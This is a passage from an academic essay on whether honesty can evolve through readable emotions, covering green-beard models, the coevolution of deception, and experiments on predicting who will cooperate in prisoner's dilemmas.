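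The trouble comes from falsebeards, the biologists' term for individuals that have the mark but never help. Suppose each act of help takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and let t be the share of true green beards and s the share of falsebeards. True green beards help everyone with the mark, so they net 3t − (t + s). Falsebeards get 3t, so they are always ahead by t + s, the amount they save by not helping. *Greenbeards* (Gardner and West, 2010) shows more formally that selection favors falsebeards at every frequency once individuals can have the mark without the helping behavior. As falsebeards take over, everyone with the mark receives less help.

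Gardner and West list Frank's 1987 paper among models that rely on an unacknowledged green beard. Some cheats in Frank's model look honest because the two types' ranges of signs overlap. But they look honest by chance, and their descendants don't inherit the look, because the model fixes how much of the sign each type tends to show. A lineage of cheats that inherited honest faces would ruin the result, but Frank's equations don't allow for one.

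The objection also applies to anger. Some models of human cooperation assume that cooperating and punishing those who don't cooperate always go together. Gardner and West classify this punishment as a harming green beard, a trait whose carriers hurt people who lack the mark. In a well-mixed population, a gene for such a trait does badly when it is rare. If harming someone lowers the carrier's fitness by 1 and the victim's by 3, selection favors the gene only once more than a quarter of the population carries it. But this calculation leaves out deterrence, which is the whole benefit of a temper in the commitment theory, so it counts more against punishment as a badge of membership than against punishment as a threat.

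Green beards do exist. In the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, cells with a certain adhesion gene stick to one another and build a fruiting body together, leaving out cells without the gene. In the red fire ant, workers with a particular gene variant use smell to identify prospective queens that lack it, and decapitate them. Most of the known cases are microbes. Gardner and West think this is because the mark and the help can be the same trait, as with stickiness, which a cell cannot fake. In humans, many developmental steps lie between a gene and a kind face, and falsebeards could arise at many of them. Side-blotched lizards complicate this explanation, because separate genes control the males' blue throats and their cooperation in guarding mates, yet strong selection in their mating system keeps the two together.

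Frank's defenders answer with the red-beard explanation. If one emotional mechanism, such as the one for sympathy, produces both cooperation and the expression that others see, then a mutation that stops a person from cooperating by damaging his sympathy will also spoil the expression. He becomes a visible cheat, and he does worse as long as people with the emotion earn more than people without it. Biologists would call the expression an index, a signal that the body can hardly produce without the quality it indicates, like a large toad's deep croak.

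This is a good reply to the view that mark and behavior must have separate genes, but it assumes that a mutation can change cooperation only by changing the emotion. A mutation might instead weaken the link between feeling and action without changing the feeling or the facial expression, so that a man is visibly sorry for his partner and robs him anyway. The red-beard explanation addresses a related worry, that expression and cooperation might have separate mechanisms. Evolution usually modifies old structures rather than building new ones, so the two probably share parts, and a change to one would often disturb the other. That seems plausible, but it makes faking difficult, not impossible, and selection may change how difficult it is.

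### When the ability to deceive evolves too

People who play prisoner's dilemmas have a reason to look for partners who will cooperate. Myagkov and Orbell observe in *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* that players therefore also have a reason to persuade others that they will cooperate, and to see through such persuasion by others. Better lying makes better detection more useful, which in turn makes better lying more useful. A theory that takes the accuracy of detection as given does not explain where this race ends.

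Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, built a model in which the evolution of deception can end in several ways. People in the model inherit preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication, numbered from 1 upward. Level 1 does not reduce fitness, and each higher level reduces it more than the one below. When two people of different levels meet, the one with the higher level has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees exactly what her victim wants and can make him believe anything about what she will do. He then does what seems best to him given that belief. If the deception fails, or if both people have the same level, they see each other's preferences perfectly and play a Nash equilibrium given those preferences.

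Whether honesty survives depends on two numbers. The deviation gain, g, is the most that one person can gain by departing from what everyone else does. Among cooperators in the standard prisoner's dilemma it is 3 − 2 = 1. The effective cost of deception, c, is the cost of a level divided by its chance of fooling someone at level 1, for whichever level makes that ratio smallest. In symbols,

c = min kₙ / q(n, 1), taken over all levels n ≥ 2,

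where kₙ is the fitness cost of level n and q(n, 1) is its chance of deceiving a person at level 1. It amounts to the lowest price of one successful deception.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are three levels worth considering:

| Level | Cost | Chance of fooling level 1 | Cost per success | Average fitness of a rare deceiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 20% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.9 |
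| 4 | 1.2 | 80% | 1.5 | 1.6 |

The effective cost of deception is 1.2, more than the gain of 1. Honest people at level 1 earn 2, and every deceiver earns less. If the cost of level 3 falls to 0.4, the effective cost drops to 0.8 and a level-3 deceiver earns 2 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 2.1, so deceivers invade.

Heller and Mohlin prove that in a prisoner's dilemma cooperation is the only outcome that can be stable, and that it is stable exactly when the gain from cheating (g) is no greater than the payoff given up to deceive (c). Universal defection is unstable because newcomers at the same level as everyone else could recognize one another, cooperate among themselves, defect against the rest and come out ahead. Game theorists call this a secret handshake. If g is greater than c, nothing is stable. They conjecture that the population would then cycle endlessly between periods when nearly everyone is naive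 and cooperative and periods when several levels coexist and cooperation breaks down.

The proof constructs a stable population in which everyone is at level 1. These people have no wish to cheat a cooperator and prefer to defect against anyone else, much like people with both a conscience and a temper. They are defenseless against a skilled liar. Fakers fail to take over because they lose more by faking than they gain, not because others detect them.

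The benefit of cooperation doesn't matter here either. When people had to spot cheats by their looks, a larger benefit helped honesty because a cheat who got caught missed out on more. In Heller and Mohlin's model, a deceiver who fails to deceive cooperates and gets a payoff of 2 like everyone else, minus only the deduction for being clever. Real liars who get caught usually lose more than that, so the model probably makes deception look safer than it is.

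Several of its assumptions favor deceivers in other ways. Victims, unlike Frank's observers, ignore how common lying is. A single trait determines how well a person both deceives and resists deception, though someone might be good at one and poor at the other. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) separates the two in a different model, Deceiver's Game X. In that game, deceivers gain from truth-tellers but give up some of their payoff to deceive. Investigators give up some of theirs to challenge deceivers, who are penalized if exposed. If detection requires this sacrifice, people may stop attempting it when liars are rare, as Frank's cooperators do.

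Heller and Mohlin also consider a case in which people in honest encounters see each other's type only some of the time and learn nothing otherwise. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is then never stable, however demanding deception is. This counts against Frank's theory, which is about exactly this sort of partial transparency. But the test of stability is severe, since the population has to withstand every possible group of newcomers and every way behavior might settle after they arrive. A society can contain a good deal of honesty for a long time and still fail it. Heller and Mohlin suggest that such cases may call for a weaker test or for following the population over time.

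Their model also shows how wasteful the race can be. In rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, suppose that level 2 always fools level 1, but being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1. Suppose also that only 5% of the population is at level 1 and the rest are at level 2. A level-2 player beats the 5%, averages 0 against everyone else and loses 1 for being at level 2, which leaves her with −0.95. A level-1 player loses to the other 95% and also ends up with −0.95. Neither type can displace the other, and everyone would be better off if nobody had learned to deceive.

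### Liars who believe themselves

An easier way to deceive may be to believe the lie. In his foreword to Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Robert Trivers suggested that if animals deceive one another, selection will favor the ability to spot deception, and this will in turn favor some self-deception. A liar who knows he is lying may reveal it in his voice or hands, and hiding the facts from himself removes those signs.

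In terms of Heller and Mohlin's model, self-deception would raise the chance of fooling people at a given cost. If it took the level-3 deceiver above from 50% to 70% at the original cost of 0.6, the effective cost of deception would fall from 1.2 to about 0.86, and cooperation would no longer be stable. But a person who misreads his own motives will also make other mistakes. Heller and Mohlin don't model any of this, but their condition suggests weighing the extra success against the extra confusion.

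Self-deception is a particularly awkward problem for the red-beard explanation. A man may feel and show real warmth when he makes a promise, then later convince himself that circumstances have changed and the promise no longer applies. An observer who correctly read his feelings when he made the promise could still be wrong about what he would do. The commitment theory requires the feeling to last until the moment of temptation.

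Self-deception can help a faker only up to a point. Someone who believes in his own good faith so thoroughly that he keeps his promises is no longer faking. To gain from deceiving himself, he has to be sincere when he makes a promise and willing to break it later, and people who deal with him more than once will notice the pattern.

### Reputation without readable minds

Perhaps people don't need to read each other's feelings if they can remember what others did. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber argued along these lines in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013). In their account, people choose partners for joint work and learn about them from past conduct and gossip. Someone who takes more than his share loses partners to fairer rivals, and someone who accepts too little does worse than he could with other partners. Competition for partners therefore pushes people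 toward dividing the gains fairly.

This doesn't explain why anyone should have a real sense of fairness rather than just skill at managing a reputation. They answer that calculation is risky. Suppose a man who believes he is alone can pocket $10, but one time in fifty he is wrong and loses future partnerships worth $1,000. Taking the money gains him $10 but costs him $20 on average. A man who never considers taking it does better, and he doesn't have to work out who might be watching. The stranger who returns the lost envelope in Frank's example could have become honest this way even if nobody had ever judged his character from his face.

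The reputation account is attractive because a record is harder to fake than an expression. A mimic can build a long record of fair dealing only by dealing fairly for a long time, which is most of what his partners wanted from him. But a record that helps predict what someone will do is itself a signal of his type, so a world with reputations is already partly transparent. Reputation therefore does not make cooperation possible between fully opaque minds.

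Binmore defends a related view that doesn't rely on genuine moral motives. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that people who keep meeting can sustain cooperation by punishing anyone who defects. He thinks people bring habits from such games into the laboratory. Somewhat more than half cooperate the first time they play a prisoner's dilemma. When people play repeatedly with new partners in experiments where they can contribute to a common fund, about 90% end up giving nothing. When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger ran such a game among the Orma in East Africa, her assistants immediately called it the "harambee" game, after the village collections that pay for schools. Contributions to a real harambee are strictly enforced, but people gave generously in her game even though it had no enforcement.

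These findings fit the idea of a habit that wears off once people learn that nobody will punish them, but they are weaker evidence against moral feelings than Binmore supposes. A conditional cooperator who found herself paying for free riders would also stop contributing, out of resentment, and total contributions would fall in the same way. Binmore himself reports that behavior in the ultimatum game hardly changes over about ten rounds. He attributes this to the game's many Nash equilibria, which let people keep rejecting low offers while their behavior stays close to an equilibrium.

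Reputation and readable feelings could easily both be at work, since a person can learn from gossip and from faces. The two explanations differ in what they predict for strangers with no record. If only reputation is at work, people who have just met should be no better than chance at telling which of them will cooperate when nobody can find out afterward, whereas Frank's theory requires them to be better than chance.

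## How well can people tell who will cooperate?

Since the early 1990s, psychologists and economists have tested whether strangers can tell who will cooperate by having people play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma for small sums and asking others to predict their choices. People usually predict somewhat better than chance if they talked with the player face to face beforehand and knew that the game was coming. With only a photograph of a resting face, they mostly do no better than guessing. It is less clear whether this modest skill would have been enough to make honesty advantageous.

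### Half an hour of conversation

Frank ran the best-known test himself, with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. In *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), they put 99 students into groups of three strangers and let them talk for 30 minutes. The students knew that each would play a prisoner's dilemma with the other two. They could make promises about the game, but the promises were not binding. Players got $2 each if both cooperated and $1 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $3 and the other got nothing. After the conversation, each student predicted what both partners would do.

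About 74% of the choices were cooperative, so anyone who predicted cooperation every time would have been right 74% of the time. The students did slightly better, at 76%. They were right in 130 of their 161 predictions of cooperation and 21 of their 37 predictions of defection. The predictions of defection are better evidence that the students could tell who would cooperate, because the partners they expected to defect did so 57% of the time, about twice the overall rate of 26%.

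Later researchers have preferred the odds ratio to raw accuracy, which depends heavily on how common cooperation is. The odds ratio is the odds that a guesser predicts cooperation when facing a cooperator, divided by the same odds when facing a defector. A ratio of 1 means the guesses are unrelated to what people do. The figures from Frank's experiment give a ratio of about 5.5.

In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) ran three studies of this kind and reanalyzed data from an earlier German one by the economist Jeannette Brosig (2002). In all four, people talked, predicted who would cooperate, and played a game they had known about beforehand.

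| Study | People | Predictions | Conversation | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | 10 minutes, in pairs | 2.6 (1.7 to 4.0) |
| Sparks and colleagues, study 1 | 60 | 168 | 25 minutes, in threes or fours | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.7) |
| Study 2 | 84 | 167 | 30 minutes, in threes | 2.2 (1.0 to 4.6) |
| Study 3 | 158 | 283 | 10 to 20 minutes, in pairs or threes | 4.0 (1.7 to 9.5) |

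When Sparks and colleagues pooled these results with Frank's and with another successful replication, by Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012), the odds ratio was 2.19 (interval 1.34 to 3.57). If people are equally good at recognizing cooperators and defectors, that corresponds to being right about 60% of the time (interval about 54% to 65%). The six studies' results varied more than chance would explain, so accuracy probably depends on the circumstances. The one clear failure to replicate had the largest groups, which may have given people less chance to study one another, but a single study is weak evidence for that explanation.

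Some details of the analysis make people look worse at predicting cooperation than they are. A few players openly said they would defect, and their partners always believed them. Sparks and colleagues excluded these cases because they wanted to know how well people see through someone who has a reason to mislead them.

Other details favor the rival explanation, that people are merely protecting their reputations. Sparks and colleagues point out that students who have just talked for half an hour with others from the same university may feel that they will meet again, even if the experimenter promises secrecy. Their third study had the highest odds ratio of the four in the table, and it was the only one in which players learned what the others had chosen. None of these experiments quite gave players one of Frank's golden opportunities to cheat.

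### When nobody knows a game is coming

Announcing the game before people talk makes the test demanding, because would-be defectors have a reason to act friendly. It also lets people ask for promises and watch how others make them. Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) argue in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* that this turns the task into lie detection. They recruited 105 American students for a study of small talk and let them chat for ten minutes in groups of three same-sex strangers. The students learned only afterward that they would play a prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two in their group.

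Two thirds of the choices were cooperative. The players made 206 guesses about how their partners had treated them and got 109 right, against 108 expected by chance. They did no better at guessing how the other two had treated each other. Outsiders who watched a film of the conversation were no better than chance if they knew about the game beforehand. Those who did not know about it did slightly better, with 228 correct guesses out of 409 against an expected 210, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. The improvement came entirely from people judging the opposite sex, which Manson and colleagues had not predicted, so it may well be an accident.

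The players seem to have guessed from their own behavior. In 87% of cases, they expected a partner to treat them as they had treated that partner, whether by cooperating or defecting. Manson and colleagues asked for the guesses after the players had made their own choices, so some players may have been justifying what they had just done. The six people who guessed each choice agreed with one another no more often than they would have by chance, so they were not responding to a sign that everyone could see.

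One result from this experiment fits poorly with any theory in which feelings show on the face. The students filled in a questionnaire on callousness and manipulation, traits that psychologists call primary psychopathy. After allowing for each guesser's own choice, Manson and colleagues found that players expected more cooperation from partners who scored higher. This gives no evidence that people can spot callous partners, and only weak evidence that callous people are charming, because the effect appeared in only some of the statistical models.

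Small talk before an unannounced game has sometimes helped people predict how a partner will play. The psychologist David DeSteno and his colleagues reported in 2012 that strangers who had talked face to face predicted each other's choices better than strangers who had chatted online. Their game let people give any number of tokens to a partner, so the researchers could measure how generous each person was.

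### Smiles, crossed arms and other signs

DeSteno's team also looked for signs of who would give less. A combination of four gestures predicted this, though no single gesture did: people who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, touched their hands and touched their faces went on to give less. To check that observers were using these cues, the team had a humanoid robot perform them. People expected the robot to give them less when it made these gestures than when it made others.

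Manson and colleagues then asked DeSteno for the instructions his team had used to count the gestures and applied them to their own films. The four cues predicted neither who defected nor whom the others suspected. The researchers' game allowed only two choices, which makes a small effect harder to detect, but the estimate was close to zero. The original finding may depend on conditions that nobody has identified, or it may have been a fluke.

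Smiles have been a better predictor of cooperation. In their 2012 replication, Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt found that people who smiled more while promising to cooperate were more likely to keep their word than people who showed contempt. In *Honest Signaling in Trust Games* (2015), Samuele Centorrino and colleagues had trustees record short video clips for the people deciding whether to send them money. Viewers sent more to trustees whose smiles looked genuine, and those trustees also returned more on average.

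Centorrino and colleagues also found that trustees smiled more convincingly when playing for higher stakes. They interpret this as evidence that a convincing smile takes effort, which people make when the reward is larger. That fits the idea of a costly signal, but it is harder to reconcile with Frank's claim that the feeling produces the sign involuntarily. If people can smile more convincingly when they have more to gain, cheats can too. Part of the link between smiling and returning money also arose because trustees with higher stakes had more to share.

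Showing that people respond to smiles is much easier than showing that they are right to do so. Krumhuber and colleagues (2007) showed 48 students at Cardiff University realistic animated faces of possible partners, who gave an authentic smile, a fake smile or no smile. The way the faces moved affected which partners the students chose. An animated face has no disposition to cheat or cooperate, so the experiment could not test whether the students chose well.

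### Faces without conversation

In *You can judge a book by its cover*, Verplaetse, Vanneste and Braeckman tested whether people's ability to recognize cooperators from appearance alone depends on when the photograph is taken. They photographed 112 people three times: with a neutral expression, during a practice round of the prisoner's dilemma, and at the moment of choosing in the real game, which could pay up to €5. In the real game, 52% cooperated. Students then guessed from the pictures who had cooperated.

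The students did no better than chance with neutral and practice pictures. With pictures from the real decision, 106 students in the first experiment identified 66% of the defectors and 59% of the cooperators. In the second experiment, 28 students again identified 66% of the defectors, but only 52% of the cooperators, which is no better than guessing. Verplaetse and colleagues had swapped many of the pictures between the two experiments, so that people shown in a practice picture in the first were shown in a picture from the real decision in the second. This makes it less likely that the defectors in the first set happened to be people who always looked untrustworthy.

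These are the best results reported from still pictures, but each experiment used only about two dozen pictures from the real decision. Adding more viewers does not help if the faces are unusual. The players also had little reason to hide their feelings, since their opponents couldn't see them. Verplaetse and colleagues accept this, though they note that the webcams were in plain view and that an experimenter was watching.

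Timing is another problem for the commitment theory. The truster must decide before the trustee does, so a guilty look at the moment of cheating comes too late to help the truster. Verplaetse and colleagues suggest that such a look could still help someone break off a deal that has not yet gone through, which is reasonable for some kinds of deal. But the theory depends on people recognizing a lasting disposition in advance, and the neutral pictures showed no sign of one.

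In *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (2012), the economists Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven studied a television game show in which contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for real prizes. They asked viewers to estimate each contestant's chance of cooperating. The estimates averaged 7 percentage points higher for contestants who went on to cooperate than for those who defected. Viewers correctly expected more cooperation from women and from contestants who volunteered a promise. Some of their success therefore came from what contestants said and from knowing which groups tend to cooperate, and viewers could use both without reading anyone's feelings.

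Studies disagree about whether people can tell from a neutral face who will cooperate. Jean-François Bonnefon, Astrid Hopfensitz and Wim De Neys (2013) reported in *The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* that people could detect trustworthy partners in a trust game from their faces, and that intelligence made no difference. People did worse if the pictures included hair and clothing, apparently because these encouraged them to think about their impressions. Bastian Jaeger and colleagues (2022) tested the idea again in *Can People Detect the Trustworthiness of Strangers Based on Their Facial Appearance?* In two studies with a total of nearly 400 students, neither the students' decisions to trust nor their explicit predictions were related to how trustworthy the people in the pictures had been. Cropping the pictures made no difference. The later result should probably count for more,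 because Jaeger's team set out to test the conditions that were supposed to reveal the skill.

### Catching liars

Researchers have studied lie detection far more than people's ability to predict cooperation, and the results are discouraging. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined studies with more than 24,000 judges in total, none of whom had special equipment or training. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed most statements, so they recognized 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

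The 60% from face-to-face games is higher than this, but the tasks differed. Many of the lies in these experiments were about trivial matters, and most judges watched a recording and couldn't ask questions. A person who has spent half an hour with a possible partner can ask for a promise and notice if he hesitates.

Machines can detect lies better than people in some settings. Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, trained a language model on true and invented written statements about people's weekend plans. The model classified about two thirds of the statements correctly, while human readers did no better than chance, so the statements contained information that the readers failed to use. But the model judged only claims about weekend plans, and nobody in the experiment had to decide whether to keep a promise.

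### Is this accurate enough for honesty to pay?

In the game used earlier to measure how accurate people have to be, cooperators do better than defectors when 2(1 − f) > 3(1 − d), where d is the share of defectors people spot and f is the share of cooperators they wrongly suspect. Some of these experiments give enough detail to calculate d and f.

| What people judged | Defectors spotted (d) | Cooperators suspected (f) | 2(1 − f) | 3(1 − d) |
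|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners after 30 minutes of talk (Frank, Gilovich and Regan) | 40% | 11% | 1.78 | 1.79 |
| Faces at the moment of decision (Verplaetse and colleagues, experiment 1) | 66% | 41% | 1.18 | 1.02 |
| The same, experiment 2 | 66% | 48% | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Neutral faces, experiment 1 | 48% | 52% | 0.96 | 1.56 |
| Lies and true statements (Bond and DePaulo) | 47% | 39% | 1.22 | 1.59 |

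Frank's students were almost exactly at the break-even point for accuracy. They rarely suspected an honest partner, but they missed most of the defectors. People who judged faces photographed at the moment of decision did better than break-even, comfortably in one experiment and barely in the other. People who judged neutral faces or tried to detect lies were clearly below it.

The pooled odds ratio from the face-to-face studies was 2.19, which is also close to the break-even point of 2.25 that applies if people make both kinds of mistake equally often. But Sparks and colleagues found that people tended to expect too much cooperation, which makes it harder to break even. If people wrongly suspect only 20% of cooperators, for example, an odds ratio of 2.19 means that they catch about 35% of defectors, but they would need to catch 47% to break even.

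These conclusions depend heavily on the payoffs. The condition assumes that cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3. In Frank's experiment, cooperating cost $1 and gave the other player only $2, and with those payoffs his students were not nearly accurate enough. If cooperating cost 1 and gave the other player 10, the same people who catch 35% of defectors and suspect 20% of cooperators would be accurate enough. Nobody knows which of these payoffs is closest to the dealings in which human feelings evolved, so we can't tell from the experiments whether people are accurate enough in general.

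The condition also applies only when nearly everyone is already honest. With the accuracy from the first photograph experiment, conditional cooperators would become more common only if they already made up more than 68% of the population, but 52% of the people in the photographed game cooperated.

A choice in the laboratory is also an imperfect guide to a person's disposition. The calculation treats everyone who defected as a defector by nature, but many people cooperate if they expect the other person to. In Manson and colleagues' experiment, more than 90% of the players treated both partners alike, which suggests some consistency from one partner to the next. The experiment doesn't show whether they would have done the same a month later or for a larger sum.

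The economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher (2005) raise a broader objection in *Altruists with Green Beards*. They accept that people predict better than chance after making promises face to face, but argue that conditional cooperation makes the choices predictable. Two people who get on well may each expect cooperation, cooperate for that reason and turn out to be right, without either having detected a lasting trait in the other. Selfish players in their data also earned more than conditional cooperators, so selection would favor selfishness despite the accurate predictions.

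Frank (2005) replied in the same journal issue. He has long held that economists may add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it does not hamper people in competing for resources. By that standard, earnings are the right thing to compare. But in his theory, the main advantage of honest people is that they can turn cheats away, which they cannot do when the experimenter assigns partners. Sparks and colleagues, for instance, never let anyone refuse to play.

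Myagkov and Orbell let people choose their partners. They divided students into two groups, seated in full view of each other, and had them play five games with partners they could not identify. Members of one group then chose whom to play with from the other, and afterward the groups switched roles. If people can recognize honest partners, the students who had cooperated in the early games should have been chosen often.

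Students who often cooperated were less popular as partners than those who never did. In the first round of experiments, 18% of the students who had never cooperated were chosen by more than one person, compared with 12% of those who had cooperated at least three times. The result surprised Myagkov and Orbell, so they repeated the experiment, and the figures were 22% and 3%. Students also bid more in auctions for partners who had never cooperated. This is the most direct evidence against Frank's mechanism, because his theory relies on how people choose partners. But only 27 of the 234 students cooperated three or more times, so a few unappealing cooperators could have had a large effect. Frank's own model also implies that a trustworthy look is worth little where honesty is that rare, though it does not explain why defectors would look better.

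### Cooperating without looking

People can also judge others by how they decide. A friend who agrees to help before asking how long it will take seems more reliable than one who asks first, even if both end up helping. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Martin Nowak (2015) modeled this in *Cooperate without looking* with their "envelope game". In each round, an envelope contains the size of the temptation to let a partner down. The first player chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. The second player sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship.

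Suppose each player gains 2 per round from cooperation and the relationship has an 80% chance of surviving each round. If the first player always cooperates, the relationship is worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 to him. His temptation to defect is 3 nine times out of ten and 30 one time in ten. If he defects, the second player loses 50 and the relationship ends.

A player who looks will cooperate when he sees 3 and defect when he sees 30, because 30 is more than the relationship is worth. For the second player, such a partner is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3.2 per round, so she does better to leave as soon as she catches him looking. If looking will end the relationship anyway, the most he can gain by looking is the temptation, which averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 30 = 5.7, less than 10. He does best not to look, and because he never knows when the temptation is large, he never gives in to it.

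More generally, if each round of cooperation is worth a and the relationship continues with probability w, this arrangement is stable when a/(1 − w) is at least the average temptation. Someone who looks would always cooperate only if the relationship were worth more than the largest temptation. Not looking therefore makes a person trustworthy in relationships that a rare, enormous temptation would otherwise end.

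Jillian Jordan and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. In one experiment, people decided whether to help someone at their own expense and could first check how much it would cost them. In another, the researchers measured how long people spent considering the cost. Participants then played a trust game with a partner who, in some conditions, knew how they had reached their decision. People were more likely to help without calculating when their partner would know. Partners trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers did return more money.

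Helping without checking the price is easier to observe than a feeling, because checking is an act. But people helped without checking more often when others could see, so some were presumably doing it to look good, and a person who can check in secret can look uncalculating at no risk. The sign remained informative in the experiment because trustworthy people gave it more often than others. It fits Frank's theory well, since guilt or affection would stop someone from wanting to check. It also fits the view that people are managing their reputations, because the envelope game requires a continuing relationship but no moral feeling.

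### From students to ancestors

This evidence shows how well people read one another today, and most of the participants were university students playing for small sums. The commitment theory is about a much longer period in which failing to spot a cheat could be disastrous. Higher stakes might make a guilty person's feelings more visible, as the difference between practice and real pictures suggests, but would also give him more reason to hide them.

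The theory itself predicts only modest accuracy. Verplaetse and colleagues argue that if cheats were easy to recognize, selection would already have removed them, and that the ones who remain must be fairly good at hiding. By the same reasoning, people could be less accurate today than they were when the moral emotions first spread. This makes the theory hard to test, because weak detection could be the result of a long contest between liars and their victims, a by-product of a general skill at reading emotions, or a sign that reading faces never mattered much to honesty.

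Strangers may also be the wrong people to study, since most of our ancestors' important dealings were probably with people they knew. The evidence about acquaintances is thin and contradictory. When Sparks and colleagues looked at the few people in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other, every prediction was correct. In their own first study, acquaintances were right 70% of the time, slightly less than the 74.5% expected by chance. Both groups were very small.

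Even if people could reliably tell from faces who will cooperate, that would not show that natural selection had linked honest feelings to honest faces. Slepian and Ames (2016), who describe the evidence on judging trustworthiness from faces as mixed, suggest another explanation. People who are trusted or distrusted all their lives because of how their faces look may come to behave as others expect. Observers would then judge them correctly, even though their faces did not reveal their feelings to begin with.

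## Which preferences evolve when they are visible, and which when they are hidden?

Laboratory experiments can't show how readable people were when moral feelings first spread. Economists have instead assumed some degree of visibility and worked out which feelings selection would then favor. Most of their models use the indirect evolutionary approach, which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. People in these models act on their preferences, their actions determine their fitness, and fitness determines which preferences become more common. A feeling can therefore affect its own spread only through how it makes a person act and how others act when they see it.

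### Why it matters that others can see

A preference can easily affect a person's fitness more through other people's reactions than through his own actions, as Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) explain in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*. If his preferences depart slightly from maximizing fitness, his own actions lose him almost nothing, because small changes around the best choice make little difference. But if others see the preference and change what they do, he can gain much more than he loses.

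In an invented example, two sellers each decide how much to bring to market, and the price is 12 minus the total they bring. If both judge the market correctly, each brings 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. Now suppose one of them is overconfident and acts as if every unit will sell for 3 more than it will. The other seller sees this, expects him to bring more, and brings only 3. The overconfident seller brings 6, the price is 3, and he earns 18. If his overconfidence had been hidden, the other seller would have brought 4, and the overconfident seller would have brought 5.5 and earned only 13.75.

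Visible overconfidence therefore spreads in this market, but it makes the sellers poorer as a group. Selection stops when everyone overestimates the price by 2.4, and each then earns about 11.5 instead of 16. Spite would have the same effect here, because a spiteful seller also brings more to market than is good for him. Where one person's effort makes the other's more productive, as in many joint projects, selection favors goodwill for the same reason. Heifetz and colleagues conclude that selection favors some visible departure from self-interest in almost every game, but whether that departure is kind depends on the game.

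### Letting any preference arise

The sellers end up worse off partly because the example allows only one sort of mutant, a seller who is more or less confident than the rest. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, removed this restriction. In their model, people from one large population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game. They can have any preferences over the game's outcomes, including a wish to cooperate no matter what or complete indifference.

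Each person has probability p of seeing the other's type exactly and otherwise learns nothing about it. These events are independent, so one person may know the other's type while the other does not know hers. Both then play a Nash equilibrium given what they want and what they know. A type's fitness is an average over encounters in which both people see (probability p²), only one sees (2p(1 − p)) or neither does ((1 − p)²).

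A population is stable if it meets two conditions. All its types must earn the same, since otherwise their shares would change. And after any small group of mutants arrives, the existing types must be able to keep behaving almost as before without the mutants out-earning them.

Dekel and colleagues found that stable outcomes must be efficient when p = 1 and must be Nash equilibria of the material game when p = 0. Efficient here means that no other way of playing, if both people adopted it, would give each of them more. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, two people who each cooperate with probability x average 2x, so the efficient outcome is for both always to cooperate. For outcomes without randomizing, the two requirements carry over to values of p close to each end. Applied to the standard prisoner's dilemma, they have these consequences:

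| Chance of seeing the other's type | What a stable outcome must be | Standard prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | Efficient | Mutual cooperation is stable |
| p just below 1 | Efficient | Neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection is stable |
| p just above 0 | A Nash equilibrium | Neither is stable |
| p = 0 | A Nash equilibrium | Mutual defection is stable |

### The secret handshake

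The secret handshake, as Robson (1989) called it in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, drives visible populations toward efficiency and also makes universal defection unstable in Heller and Mohlin's model. With the standard payoffs, a mutant who cooperates only with fellow mutants gets 2 from each of them and 0 from a defector, while a defector gets 0 from everyone.

If mutants make up a share x of the population, their average payoff is 2x, and the average for the whole population is 2x². The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(2x − 2x²) = 2x²(1 − x), which is positive for every x between 0 and 1. The mutants take over however few they are at the start, but they spread slowly while they are rare. Growing from 1% to 10% of the population takes about 46 of the equation's units of time, while growing from 10% to 90% takes fewer than 7.

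These mutants are green beards that help only one another, and the equivalent of falsebeards can ruin them. Someone who gives the handshake and then defects gets 3 from every mutant he meets. The argument in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* was about a safer case, where a game has several evolutionarily stable strategies and some yield higher payoffs than others. Suppose two people get 4 each if both use a new method, 2 each if both use the old one, and nothing if their methods differ. Mutants in a population that uses the old method can recognize one another and switch to the new one. A faker who sticks to the old method with them gets 0, so nobody gains by faking.

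In Dekel and colleagues' model, fakers can't succeed in the prisoner's dilemma either, but only because the model assumes that people see each other's preferences directly, rather than a sign that could be copied. The model therefore doesn't address how deception evolves.

### What kind of conscience survives in full view?

The handshake rules out mutual defection when p = 1, so mutual cooperation is the only outcome that could be stable. Altruists cannot sustain it. If everyone valued the other person's payoff as much as their own, they would always cooperate, even with a mutant they could see was selfish. The mutant would get 3 from each of them, while they got 2 from one another.

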